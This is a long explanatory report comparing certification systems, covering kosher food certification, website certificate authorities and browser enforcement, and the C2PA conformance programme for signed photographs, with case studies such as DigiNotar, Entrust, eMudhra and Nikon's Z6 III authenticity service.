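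Shoppers who keep kosher won't buy processed food that lacks a kosher symbol, and a company can lose a sale even when they merely doubt the symbol it uses. One shopper told Sigman about paying a few cents more for flour with the OU's mark because they had forgotten whether the agency on the cheaper bag was acceptable. Economists predict that buyers will treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that holds here because these shoppers know what to look for and will go without.

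### Scandals and error rates

The worst known fraud involved meat under OU supervision. In 1987 an employee revealed that a Chicago poultry company connected with Shelat Kosher Foods was packing non-kosher food as kosher at night, after the OU's supervisor had gone home. A surprise visit confirmed the story. The company allegedly bought chicken for about 40 cents a pound and sold it as kosher for $2.25. The fraud reached customers in as many as 22 states, and a court ordered the recall of about 350,000 pounds of meat and poultry. The companies agreed to stop selling kosher food, and they or their officers paid $250,000, most of it to the OU.

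Private inspectors had missed the fraud until someone inside the company talked, and a state attorney general had to secure the recall. The state used its general consumer-protection law, not its kosher statute. Courts have since struck down several states' kosher statutes, including New York's in 2002, because they made governments enforce a religious definition. Most states had hardly enforced theirs, so the statutes contributed little to the agencies' success. Trademark law contributed more, because it lets an agency stop others from copying its symbol. One agency complained to Sigman that Chinese factories had been passing off copied certificates as their own.

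Mistakes are more common than fraud. One plant swapped the labels for tuna and octopus, which is not kosher. *Kashrus Magazine* was reporting more than 200 mislabelled products a year when Sigman wrote. That is roughly one in 700, based on Lytton's later count of 135,000 kosher products, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

New York's kosher inspectors recorded between 84 and 105 violations a year from 1998 to 2001, in 7,000 to 8,500 inspections a year, or slightly more than one per hundred inspections. This rate doesn't measure how often private certifiers err, because some of the businesses cited had no private certificate and others had a rabbi's approval but broke the state's stricter Orthodox rules. The figures are also weak evidence about packaged food, where the certification agencies do most of their work.

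The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013) reports Lytton's finding that kosher fraud is now extremely rare. Sigman's interviews suggest the same, but they covered only eight people, most of them in or close to the trade, and Sigman concedes that nobody knows how much fraud there is. Although nobody can reliably measure the improvement since 1925, it is probably real, given how large the early estimates of fraud were and how many people now look for errors.

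### What the two trades share

Fire insurers and observant Jews both knew what they wanted from a certificate, lost something when it was wrong, and could act on what they learned. Private auditing has failed badly in parts of the food industry that lacked such customers. Lytton recalls that an auditing firm rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people in 2008 and 2009. Federal inspectors later found dead rodents and holes in the roof. Few shoppers could have named the auditor or avoided its clients. Insurers that buy verified photographs are in much the same position as the fire insurers of 1900, while most people scrolling past a picture are closer to the shoppers who bought peanut butter.

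Product safety and kosher certifiers also inspect factories repeatedly. This is affordable because a factory keeps making the same product, so one visit covers thousands of switches or boxes of cake mix. A certifier could treat a phone model the same way, but checking what each photograph shows is more like supervising kosher slaughter, where each animal must be inspected.

Finally, a scandal could in principle ruin the reputation of either kind of certifier. The threat is real for food companies: Sigman found that a restaurant caught cheating on purpose loses its certificate, cannot get another, and soon closes. It is less credible for a dominant certifier. The OU tightened its supervision after the Shelat fraud, but there is no sign that it lost business, and Sigman suggests that consumers saw it as a fellow victim. A small agency might not have survived. If a leading certifier of photographs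 passed a convincing fake, the public might blame the forger and keep trusting the badge.

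## Website certificates: browsers as enforcers of a private system

Kosher certifiers depend on customers who know what to look for, but people visiting a bank's website don't need that knowledge, because the browser checks the site's certificate before loading the page and warns them if something is wrong. Nearly every page people open now has a certificate, although no general law requires one. Advocates of signed media cite this precedent more than any other.

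### What a website certificate proves

When a browser opens an "https" address, it encrypts the connection so that nobody along the way, such as the owner of a café's wi-fi network, can read or alter the traffic. Encryption alone does not protect a visitor who has connected to an impostor, so the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority that ties its public key to its domain, such as example.com. The site must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

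To get the usual kind of certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the domain. The authority generates a random string, and the applicant publishes it at a set address on the site or in the domain's entry in the internet's address directory. The authority's computers look for it there. Software at both ends can do this in seconds. The authority does not check what the site sells or whether its owner is honest.

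Certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys, called root keys, offline and use them to certify intermediate keys, which sign the certificates that websites use. A browser comes with a list of accepted roots and follows the chain of signatures from the site's certificate to the intermediate and then to the root. If the root isn't on the list, the browser shows the visitor a full-page warning.

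### Who decides which authorities count

Website owners choose the authority and pay any fee, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Visitors almost never know which authority certified a site, so paying for a careful one wins the owner no extra customers. It also gives the owner little protection because, with few exceptions, any authority that browsers accept can issue a certificate for any domain. A bank that uses the strictest authority is still exposed to mistakes by the most careless one. Without supervision, authorities would have a strong incentive to compete by checking less.

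Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supervise the certificate authorities. Each decides which roots its software accepts. An authority has to pass yearly audits, report its mistakes in public and follow rules that authorities and browser makers write together. The audits have the same weakness as Gujarat's old pollution audits, because the party being audited selects and pays the auditor. But the browser makers can also remove an authority on their own judgement. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that an authority must offer Chrome's users more value than risk, so Google does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm.

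In the terms of Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, the threat of removal by browsers makes a certificate authority's reputation worth far more than the fee for any one certificate, since hardly any website will buy a certificate that makes browsers warn visitors away. Rating agencies faced no comparable penalty for inflating the grades of mortgage securities.

### From a third of page loads to nearly all of them

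In 2015, between 30% and 45% of page loads in Chrome used encrypted connections, depending on the type of device. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share reached 95% to 99% around 2020 and has barely moved since. Its latest figures, from October 2025, exclude private addresses such as home routers and office networks, and put the share at nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

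Free certificates removed the main practical obstacle to encrypting websites. Site owners had usually paid for a certificate each year and installed it by hand. In December 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority backed by Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opened to the public, offering free certificates that software could request and renew. By its own count, it served 46 million websites in June 2017 and 192 million in February 2020. Over the same period, the share of page loads using encryption rose from 58% to 81%, according to the Firefox data it used, which showed lower figures than Chrome's. Large companies, which account for much of the web's traffic, could always afford certificates, so Let's Encrypt probably increased the number of encrypted sites more than the share of encrypted page loads.

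In August 2014, Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results. It said the change affected fewer than 1% of searches and counted for less than the quality of a page. Many businesses depend on search traffic and couldn't tell how much encryption affected their ranking, so the change may have led more of them to adopt it than its small weight suggests.

Chrome's "Not secure" warning was a more visible penalty for unencrypted sites. It first appeared in January 2017 on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and Chrome extended it to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Google reported in February 2018 that more than 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was already encrypted, so the July extension cannot explain most of the rise in encryption. But Google had announced its plan in 2016, and some site owners must have switched early to avoid the label.

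Governments also encouraged encryption. In June 2015 the White House told U.S. federal agencies to encrypt all their public websites by the end of 2016. The European Union's data protection law, in effect since 2018, names encryption among the ways to protect personal data. Neither rule required every private website to hold a certificate, and federal sites are a small part of the web.

Adoption of website certificates grew as they became free and as browsers began to penalise sites without them. These changes overlapped, and no experiment has separated their effects. Still, this history gives little support to the idea that a price premium will spread certification.

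Even then, a few sites remained unencrypted. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that for many of them the switch was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google therefore planned that, from October 2026, Chrome would by default ask all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site for the first time. In a trial, the typical user saw fewer than one such warning a week. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) notes that other browsers already offered similar settings, but Chrome's size makes its default matter more.

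### DigiNotar and the public logs

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one that covered every Google address. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Iranian internet users. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 IP addresses had probably been exposed. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not tell the public.

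The fraud became public in late August because an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites used, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers would have accepted. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its own websites, took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt in September.

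Owners of most other sites had no such protection and no way to learn that an authority had issued a certificate in their name. Google engineers proposed a remedy called Certificate Transparency. Before an authority issues a certificate, it submits a draft to logs that anyone can read. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. The certificate carries these timestamps, and the browser rejects it if they are missing. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since spring 2018.

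The logs use hashes so that their operators cannot secretly rewrite entries. A log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Changing or deleting any entry would change that final hash, and anyone who had saved the old one would notice. To prove that a log with a billion entries contains a particular certificate, an operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, one for each round of pairing.

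A bank can now watch the logs for its own name and complain if it finds a certificate it never requested. Helme (2026) stresses in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that the logs detect bad certificates but don't stop authorities from issuing them. The logs still make discovery much more likely, so the threat of removal is a stronger deterrent.

### Symantec, Entrust and two removals in 2025

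In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Employees of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had made it as a test. The company eventually admitted to more than 2,600 improper test certificates, most of them for domains that nobody had registered. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs.

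Google then concluded that Symantec had let partner firms issue at least 30,000 certificates without proper supervision. Symantec replied that its partners had wrongly issued only 127 and that these had harmed nobody. The two figures measure different things, since a certificate can be correct even if the firm that issued it skipped a required check. Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates, finishing in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert.

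The browser makers acted against DigiNotar within days but took well over a year to remove Symantec. DigiNotar's false certificates were already being used against people, which made speed more urgent. Symantec was also harder to remove quickly because its certificates had made up more than 30% of those in use in early 2015, and an abrupt removal would have broken a large part of the web. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had still not switched.

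Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost Google's trust in 2024 without any known attack. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) traces its problems with Mozilla and other browser programmes back to 2020. In spring 2024, Entrust disclosed more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information, and it resisted revoking them on time. Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, telling customers that the events had "no security implications".

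Wilkinson had a point, because a missing field does not let anyone impersonate a bank. Google argued that an authority that handles small errors badly can't be relied on when it makes a dangerous one. The main browser makers agreed on the penalty, whether or not it was proportionate. DigiCert, which competes with Entrust, lists the cut-off dates for new certificates as 11 November 2024 at Chrome, 15 November at Apple and 30 November at Mozilla. Entrust later sold this part of its business to Sectigo, another authority.

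Browsers treated Let's Encrypt more gently after a bug in its own checks affected about 3 million certificates in 2020. Let's Encrypt left more than a million of them in place past the revocation deadline, arguing that revoking them would break too many sites, and browsers continued to accept its certificates. It had found and disclosed the problem itself within days, but its size may also have protected it.

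The logs also help browser makers remove an authority gradually. Chrome checks the timestamp a log has added, rejects certificates dated after a deadline and accepts earlier ones until they expire. Because the log writes the timestamp, the authority can't avoid the deadline by backdating certificates. Google used this method again in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives much the same reasons as Google gave for removing Entrust and sets the deadline at 31 July 2025. Certificates issued in the name of Taiwan's cabinet were among those affected, so an American company was in effect telling part of a foreign government to find another supplier. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes the two removals as another case of a familiar failure, in which authorities never absorb what browsers expect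 of them.

### eMudhra, October 2026

The most recent major case shows how quickly browser makers can act and how little audits may catch. eMudhra, an Indian company, won the browsers' trust in 2018, helped by its record in the government's Digital India programme, according to MK in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list*. In April 2025, eMudhra generated eight intermediate keys incorrectly.

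In the system eMudhra used, a private key is a number *d*, and the matching public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve. Anyone can calculate the public key from *d*, but nobody has a practical way to calculate *d* from the public key if *d* is a random 384-bit number. All eight of eMudhra's private keys were below 256, and one of them was 4, though the certificates looked normal in every other respect. Helme recovered the keys on a laptop in less than a second by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key.

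A forger with one of these keys could have impersonated any website. The flaw lasted about 18 months and got through two independent audits, Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. An outside researcher who goes by the name Wayne finally found it. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Wayne used each of the eight keys to sign a short message to the browser makers, which proved that the keys were no longer secret.

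Google received the report on Saturday 17 October at 18:05 UTC. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome could block the keys without users updating or restarting it. Mozilla heard two hours later and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Apple followed on Monday and Microsoft on Tuesday. On Thursday eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the certificate business. Otto's *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (2026) records that the company's shares had fallen 40% in two days. Website certificates brought in only about 1% of eMudhra's revenue, so losing that business alone can't account for the fall. Investors evidently feared for its reputation in other businesses too.

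The logs made the damage much easier to assess. They contained no website certificates from the eight intermediates, and the main browsers reject certificates that no log has recorded, so they would have rejected any forgery. But most programs that download updates or move data between servers check neither the logs nor the lists of revoked certificates, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the keys against them. Browser makers cannot directly impose their rules on software they don't control.

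Removal also caused problems for ordinary users. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public file on the incident, links to complaints that two Indian government sites would no longer load. India's technology ministry opened an investigation but accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering" about the case. After eMudhra's announcement, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more of eMudhra's intermediate authorities had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust.

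Browser makers also set deadlines for certificate authorities that have done nothing wrong. Chrome intends to stop accepting one common type of authority key on 15 March 2027 as part of its move to cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reports that visitors to sites that miss the deadline will see a full-page warning. A legislature would rarely change a technical rule for the whole web on a few months' notice, as Chrome is doing.

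### The costlier certificate that visitors ignored

From 2007, certificate authorities also offered "extended validation" certificates, for which staff checked that a company legally existed and had authorised the request. They charged far more for these than for basic certificates. Browsers displayed the company's name next to the address, often in green, and this visible mark of identity was meant to justify the higher price.

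Visitors paid the mark little attention. Collin Jackson, Daniel Simon and colleagues tested it in 2007 by asking people to tell real sites from fake ones. Untrained participants did not notice it and did no better than those who were not shown it. Participants who had read a help file on the browser's security features were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as genuine.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), by Christopher Thompson, Martin Shelton and other researchers, most of them at Google, combined surveys with an experiment on Chrome users. A mark can protect people only if they behave differently when it is absent, but removing the company name did not make users noticeably more reluctant to type in passwords or card numbers.

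The mark could also mislead people who did notice it. In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, legally registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate in that name. The well-known payments company of the same name was registered in Delaware. Safari displayed the name on Carroll's site. The certificate authority had correctly verified the name of his company, but visitors would have taken it for the payments company. Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a secondary panel in 2019.

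Like TRUSTe's privacy seals, the ordinary padlock could also be mistaken for a sign that a site was trustworthy. PhishLabs, a security company, found that 49% of sites set up to steal passwords displayed the padlock in the third quarter of 2018, up from 25% a year earlier. The certificates for those sites were mostly accurate, because the thieves did control the domains, which had names resembling a bank's. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon in 2023.

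Certificates protected people on the web mainly because software acted on them automatically. A "cr" badge that readers must notice, click and interpret is more like the green company name than the full-page warning.

### Trying the same arrangement on photographs

Much of the web's certificate system could be adapted to authenticate media. Device makers can sign photographs automatically and at almost no cost per picture, as Let's Encrypt signs certificates. Verification software can reject certificates from a careless authority, and C2PA keeps a trust list for this purpose. A public log of certificates issued to publishers and camera makers would let a newspaper find out that somebody had obtained one in its name.

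Old media would be harder to bring into the system than old websites. The owner of a website from 1998 can get a certificate today because they still control the domain, but nobody can now sign a 1998 photograph at the moment of capture. Most cameras already in use will never sign anything either. Free certificates raised coverage on the web within a few years partly because every existing site could apply.

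Penalties would also cause more lasting damage. When Chrome rejected Entrust, websites bought certificates elsewhere and lost nothing permanent. A news agency could not repeat the original signing of 50,000 photographs if the authority behind them were no longer trusted. Trusted time-stamps would reduce the problem by showing which pictures predated a key leak or a deadline. They would not help in a case like eMudhra's, where the keys were unsafe from the start.

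The largest difference is that a browser handles every page its user opens, so it detects when a certificate is missing. Four companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses. If they all reject an authority, its customers' certificates stop working for nearly all users. Browser makers acted as gatekeepers, firms that control access to users and can refuse a certifier's work, and their power took the place of a law.

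A photograph may pass from a phone to an editing program, a messaging app, a social network and a television screen. No firm controls all of these, and any of them can drop the record of the photograph's origin. Chrome could warn about unsigned pictures on web pages, but it doesn't control what people see inside other companies' apps. The warning would also be useless while few pictures are signed. If 1% were signed, someone who looks at 200 pictures a day would see 198 warnings, almost all of them on harmless pictures. Chrome could warn about every unencrypted page in 2018 because most traffic was already encrypted.

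The firms that could screen photographs also have weaker motives than browser makers. A warning about an unencrypted page does little harm to a browser maker, since the site's owner can fix the problem and the user keeps the same browser. A social network that marked its users' holiday pictures as suspect would annoy the people whose posts it depends on. Insurers and picture agencies have better reasons to refuse unsigned photographs, but they can only refuse those submitted to them.

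Even on the web, governments do not fully accept private gatekeepers. Google makes the Chrome browser and also runs a certificate authority, so it has power over its competitors. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law that requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities supervised by its member states, and to show users the website owner's identity. Mozilla and many security researchers had objected to earlier drafts because they feared browsers would be unable to remove an unsafe authority quickly. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify the authorities, and a regulator can order them to restore the certificate.

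## The C2PA conformance programme: who vouches for signed media

C2PA decides which certificate authorities to trust for signed media, as browser makers do for the web. Since June 2025 it has also assessed the products that create and read Content Credentials. Before then, any company could build the free, published standard into a product and say that it complied. Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the assessments, explained that C2PA had written a specification but couldn't control how companies used it. Trust over IP (ToIP), an industry group that works on digital identity, summarises his talk to the group in *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). The new conformance programme gives C2PA a role like that of UL or the browser makers, though C2PA checks less than UL and has less power than the browser makers.

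### From application to certificate

The programme covers products that create Content Credentials, such as cameras, editing software and AI image generators. It also covers certificate authorities and products that read the credentials, which C2PA calls validators. A camera maker begins by sending C2PA an expression of interest and signing a legal agreement. It doesn't have to become a C2PA member.

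Next, the company describes its security design. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the form covers the systems the product relies on, how the product generates and stores its signing keys, and what protects it from misuse. The company supplies diagrams and documents, and the programme's staff raise any questions. C2PA based its requirements on a study of likely threats. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) mentions stolen keys, misuse of the product itself, break-ins at the servers it depends on, and impostors that pose as an approved product when requesting a certificate.

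C2PA then sets the product's assurance level, which indicates how confident a viewer can be that the product signs only what its designers intended. There are two levels so far. Level 2 is stricter, and its requirements include hardware that protects the keys and fresh evidence of the device's condition with a certificate request. The level C2PA gives a product is a maximum, and an individual copy may receive a lower one. For example, the same camera app might qualify for Level 2 on a phone with a secure chip but only Level 1 on an older phone. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

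C2PA adds each product it accepts to a public list of conforming products and sends the company a letter, which the company takes to a certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. SSL.com, one of those authorities, explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it checks the letter, verifies that the company legally exists, and confirms which product will use the key. It then issues a certificate that includes the assurance level.

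C2PA alone decides which products conform, and no certificate authority may issue a trusted certificate to a product that C2PA has not accepted. A camera maker therefore gains little by shopping for a lenient authority, although authorities can still differ in how carefully they check a company's identity. Bond issuers faced no such central check and could take a weak bond from one rating agency to the next in search of a better rating.

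A viewer sees much less detail than the certificate contains. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three possible results of checking a file. "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on the trust list. "Valid" means that the record is intact but the signer may not be on the list. The third result is that no Content Credentials are found. The guidance doesn't mention assurance levels here, so a viewer who sees "trusted" may not know whether the signing key was stored in protected hardware. Many viewers will also struggle to remember that a "valid" record can come from a signer nobody has vetted.

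The programme does not vouch for photographers. Perry and Scouten describe a separate, optional signature for people and organisations, designed by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). A news publisher can sign with its own certificate. Few individuals have their own certificate, so a platform such as Adobe can confirm that someone controls certain social media accounts or holds an identity document, and sign a statement saying so. In November 2025 the group was still preparing interim rules for publishers' certificates, based largely on the system for secure email. A viewer who wants to know which newspaper signed a picture must rely on a second set of certifiers, whose rules are less settled than C2PA's.

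### What C2PA checks and what companies assert

C2PA launched the programme before it could test applicants' claims, so companies asserted that they met the requirements. Perry said in May 2025 that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Auditing was complicated and C2PA wanted to start quickly. It planned to introduce independent assessments and higher assurance levels later.

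C2PA does not appear to have introduced independent confirmation of companies' claims yet. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten called the existing programme an interim version, 0.1. They tentatively listed version 1.0, with four levels and independent confirmation, for the second quarter of 2026. C2PA's guidance for buyers, published in July 2026, does not mention outside assessors.

C2PA and its partners sometimes describe the existing checks as stricter than they are. The guidance calls a place on the list an "independent signal" and says that products "must demonstrate correctness" to be listed. Leo Grove, SSL.com's chief executive, writes in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that "conformance testing" means the tools behave as they claim to. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that certification rests largely on companies'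 own reports, and that nobody examines how a product works or reads its source code. Most of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency.

Both accounts can be partly right. Staff who read an application and question the company may well catch a poor design, such as a key stored where any app could copy it, but they are unlikely to catch a product that differs from its documents or a flaw that its designers overlooked. TRUSTe similarly relied on applicants' self-assessments, whereas UL tests the product and then visits the factory.

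Golaszewski and colleagues go further in the abstract of their technical paper, writing that the programme certifies products "without technical review or defined requirements". That is too sweeping for cameras and other products that create records, because C2PA publishes security requirements for them at each level. The criticism is stronger for the software that reads the records, which viewers rely on to learn that something is wrong. The researchers found that C2PA had set no security requirements for this software.

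By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. The guidance gives no count of certificate authorities. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Admitting them all at the pace of the first eleven months would take over three and a half years, although some will never apply and C2PA expects to speed up. Independent tests would make each assessment slower and more expensive, which is how BBBOnLine built up a backlog. C2PA could reduce the burden by testing a random sample of listed products, much as the researchers in Gujarat re-checked a fifth of the auditors' readings.

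### Who runs the programme and who pays

C2PA's Steering Committee governs the programme, and a Conformance Task Force administers it. Under C2PA's charter, in the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), the committee must seek consensus. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of at least 75% of active members. Companies at the top and middle membership levels both pay an annual sponsorship fee, but only those at the top level can take part in the committee. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, according to C2PA.

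Companies that make or use signing products therefore write the rules for those products. The task force's co-chairs include employees of Google and the chip designer Arm, and Google's phone was the first to reach the highest level. Google has a strong security team and may have been ready first, so this is not evidence of favouritism. Google has a similar double role on the web. The programme's legal agreements provide for mediation and other ways to settle disputes, but a camera maker that suspected unequal treatment would have no neutral body to consult.

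Applicants also need to get certificates from certificate authorities, which set their own prices. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the cost depends on the authority and the assurance level. SSL.com gives qualifying products a free Level 1 certificate for a year, along with up to 10,000 time-stamps, and charges for technical support, automation and warranties. The free allowance suits a small developer but is too small for a popular app, since 1,000 people each taking one time-stamped picture a day would use it up in ten days. In May 2025, C2PA was also planning a fee structure for the programme itself.

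In Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings, a certifier inflates its verdicts when the fee outweighs the reputation it risks. SSL.com gains no fee by approving a bad applicant for a free certificate, though the hope of selling that customer a premium service later might tempt it. C2PA has a different reason to be lenient. Its members want the standard to spread, and every product it rejects or delays slows that down. They also want people to trust the badge, which gives them a reason to be strict. Nobody can yet say which motive will prove stronger. Insurers that cover losses from fakes have a much simpler reason to want strict checks, but they do not run the programme.

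Some companies can both supply a client's authentication system and issue the certificate that makes viewers' software trust it. Tauth Labs, for example, sells such systems to financial firms, communications companies and local governments, and is also a certificate authority on C2PA's list. This gives it an interest in seeing its clients pass, similar to that of SOC 2 software vendors. C2PA's own assessment of the product is the main safeguard against this conflict of interest.

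### Retiring the first trust list

Cameras and editing programs were signing files years before the conformance programme began. C2PA kept an interim trust list for these early signers, and its public checking site, Verify, used the list to tell known signers from unknown ones. The programme's new list holds certificate authorities to stricter rules, which are set out in a public certificate policy.

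C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, but companies already on it could keep signing until their certificates expired. C2PA promises that content signed while a certificate was valid "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". It also wants checking software to distinguish this content from content signed under the new rules. In effect, a photograph signed in 2024 keeps its record but shows a lower status, because the older system had weaker safeguards.

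C2PA cannot guarantee "always", because its FAQs say that checking software may honour the interim list but doesn't have to. A newspaper's archive of early signed photographs could therefore pass in one program and be attributed to an unknown signer in another. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, Verify was still using the interim list after the freeze. C2PA's guidance from July 2026 describes Verify's results in terms of the new list, so the site had apparently switched by then.

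Expired certificates have already caused unaltered media to fail verification. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, whose office oversees the state's elections. The image passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This matters because federal law requires American officials to keep election records for 22 months. Trusted time-stamps are supposed to prevent such failures. C2PA now keeps a separate trust list for the authorities that issue time-stamps, and SSL.com includes time-stamps with its free certificates.

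### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update for its Z6 III camera that included an "Authenticity Service" to increase "the credibility of images" (Nikon, 2025). Registered photographers received certificates that allowed the camera to sign their pictures. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that someone could use one of the camera's ordinary functions to bypass the authenticity check. In one demonstration, the camera signed an AI-generated image. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that Horshack was a user of DPReview, a forum for camera enthusiasts.

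Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) published Nikon's suspension notice on 5 September. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed everyone who had registered. According to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, the company invalidated every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong, and told photographers they could no longer use those credentials to prove where a picture came from.

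The certificates were not revoked as soon as the revocation was announced. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, about two months after Nikon suspended the service. By comparison, Chrome and Firefox blocked eMudhra's unsafe keys within hours. Nikon promised to announce when its service would resume, but no reliable report gives a date.

Even a prompt revocation would have achieved little, because much of the software that checks photographs did not take it into account. heise online's *Photo news* notes that other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its title. Months after the revocation, Golaszewski and colleagues tried Horshack's AI image in two validators that had passed C2PA's programme. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit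 reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

Horshack got the camera to sign something it should not have signed, without breaking any cryptography. The camera's key was genuine and the signature was mathematically correct. C2PA argues in its FAQs that nobody can feasibly forge Content Credentials because a forger would first have to defeat modern cryptography. But cryptography protects a record only after the device creates it, and cannot ensure that the record was accurate to begin with.

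Nikon ran the service and issued the certificates, so the case reflects more on the company and the checking software than on the conformance programme, which was then three months old. But it does show what a document review can miss. One customer with a camera took about a week to find a flaw that Nikon's engineers had overlooked and would presumably have left out of their written description of the security design. Tests on shop-bought cameras would have been more likely to reveal it.

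### Two security studies

Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the standard, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, which means writing a protocol as a mathematical model and using software to search for ways an attacker could interfere with it. A formal search covers every case the model allows, including unusual ones that ordinary testing can miss because it tries only particular cases.

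The researchers judged the system by five goals. C2PA claims two of them: validators should detect tampering with the record and changes to the parts of the file that the signature covers. The researchers consider another three essential: the device and the validator should agree on when the file was signed, different validators should agree with each other, and no part of the file should be open to undetected changes. They concluded that the system met none of the five.

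Some of the weaknesses come from deliberate choices to protect privacy. Validators don't have to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, because asking the authority online could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues respond that a validator could download a list of revoked certificates and search it privately, but the standard forbids validators to use such lists. C2PA also lets a device leave certain details, such as location, outside the signature so that a photographer can remove them later, as someone working in a war zone may need to. But a forger could change the location instead. The researchers altered the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming validator displayed the false place without a warning. Viewers therefore can't learn from an assurance level which details the signature protects.

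The formal analysis showed that an attacker can replace a picture's time-stamp without the validator detecting the change, so the displayed date may not be the original. Until C2PA ties time-stamps more firmly to the signed record, an editor needs other evidence to decide whether a picture of a flood is new or from last year.

These findings show that certain deceptions are possible, but not how common they are. Nobody appears to have counted how many deceptive pictures carry a trusted record, so a viewer who relies on the badge could be wrong one time in ten or one time in 10,000. The findings still justify the researchers' advice against relying on the system yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, where a single well-made forgery can be worth a great deal of effort.

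The researchers want C2PA to require checks for revoked certificates, secure the timestamps, protect the whole file and make validators give consistent results. They also call for independent security audits of certified products and clearer public statements about the system's limits. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the standard, released in early 2026. C2PA said this version updated how it validates data and detects tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues say version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. C2PA does not seem to have replied publicly to the study.

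Young and colleagues at Microsoft spent several months in 2025 studying the wider field of media authentication. They compared signed provenance records, invisible watermarks and stored fingerprints of pictures, and considered how each method holds up as people capture, edit, share and check media. They examined both technical attacks and attacks on how people interpret the results. They were especially concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make a synthetic picture appear authentic or an authentic one appear synthetic. For example, a politician caught on camera could use the second kind to discredit a real picture.

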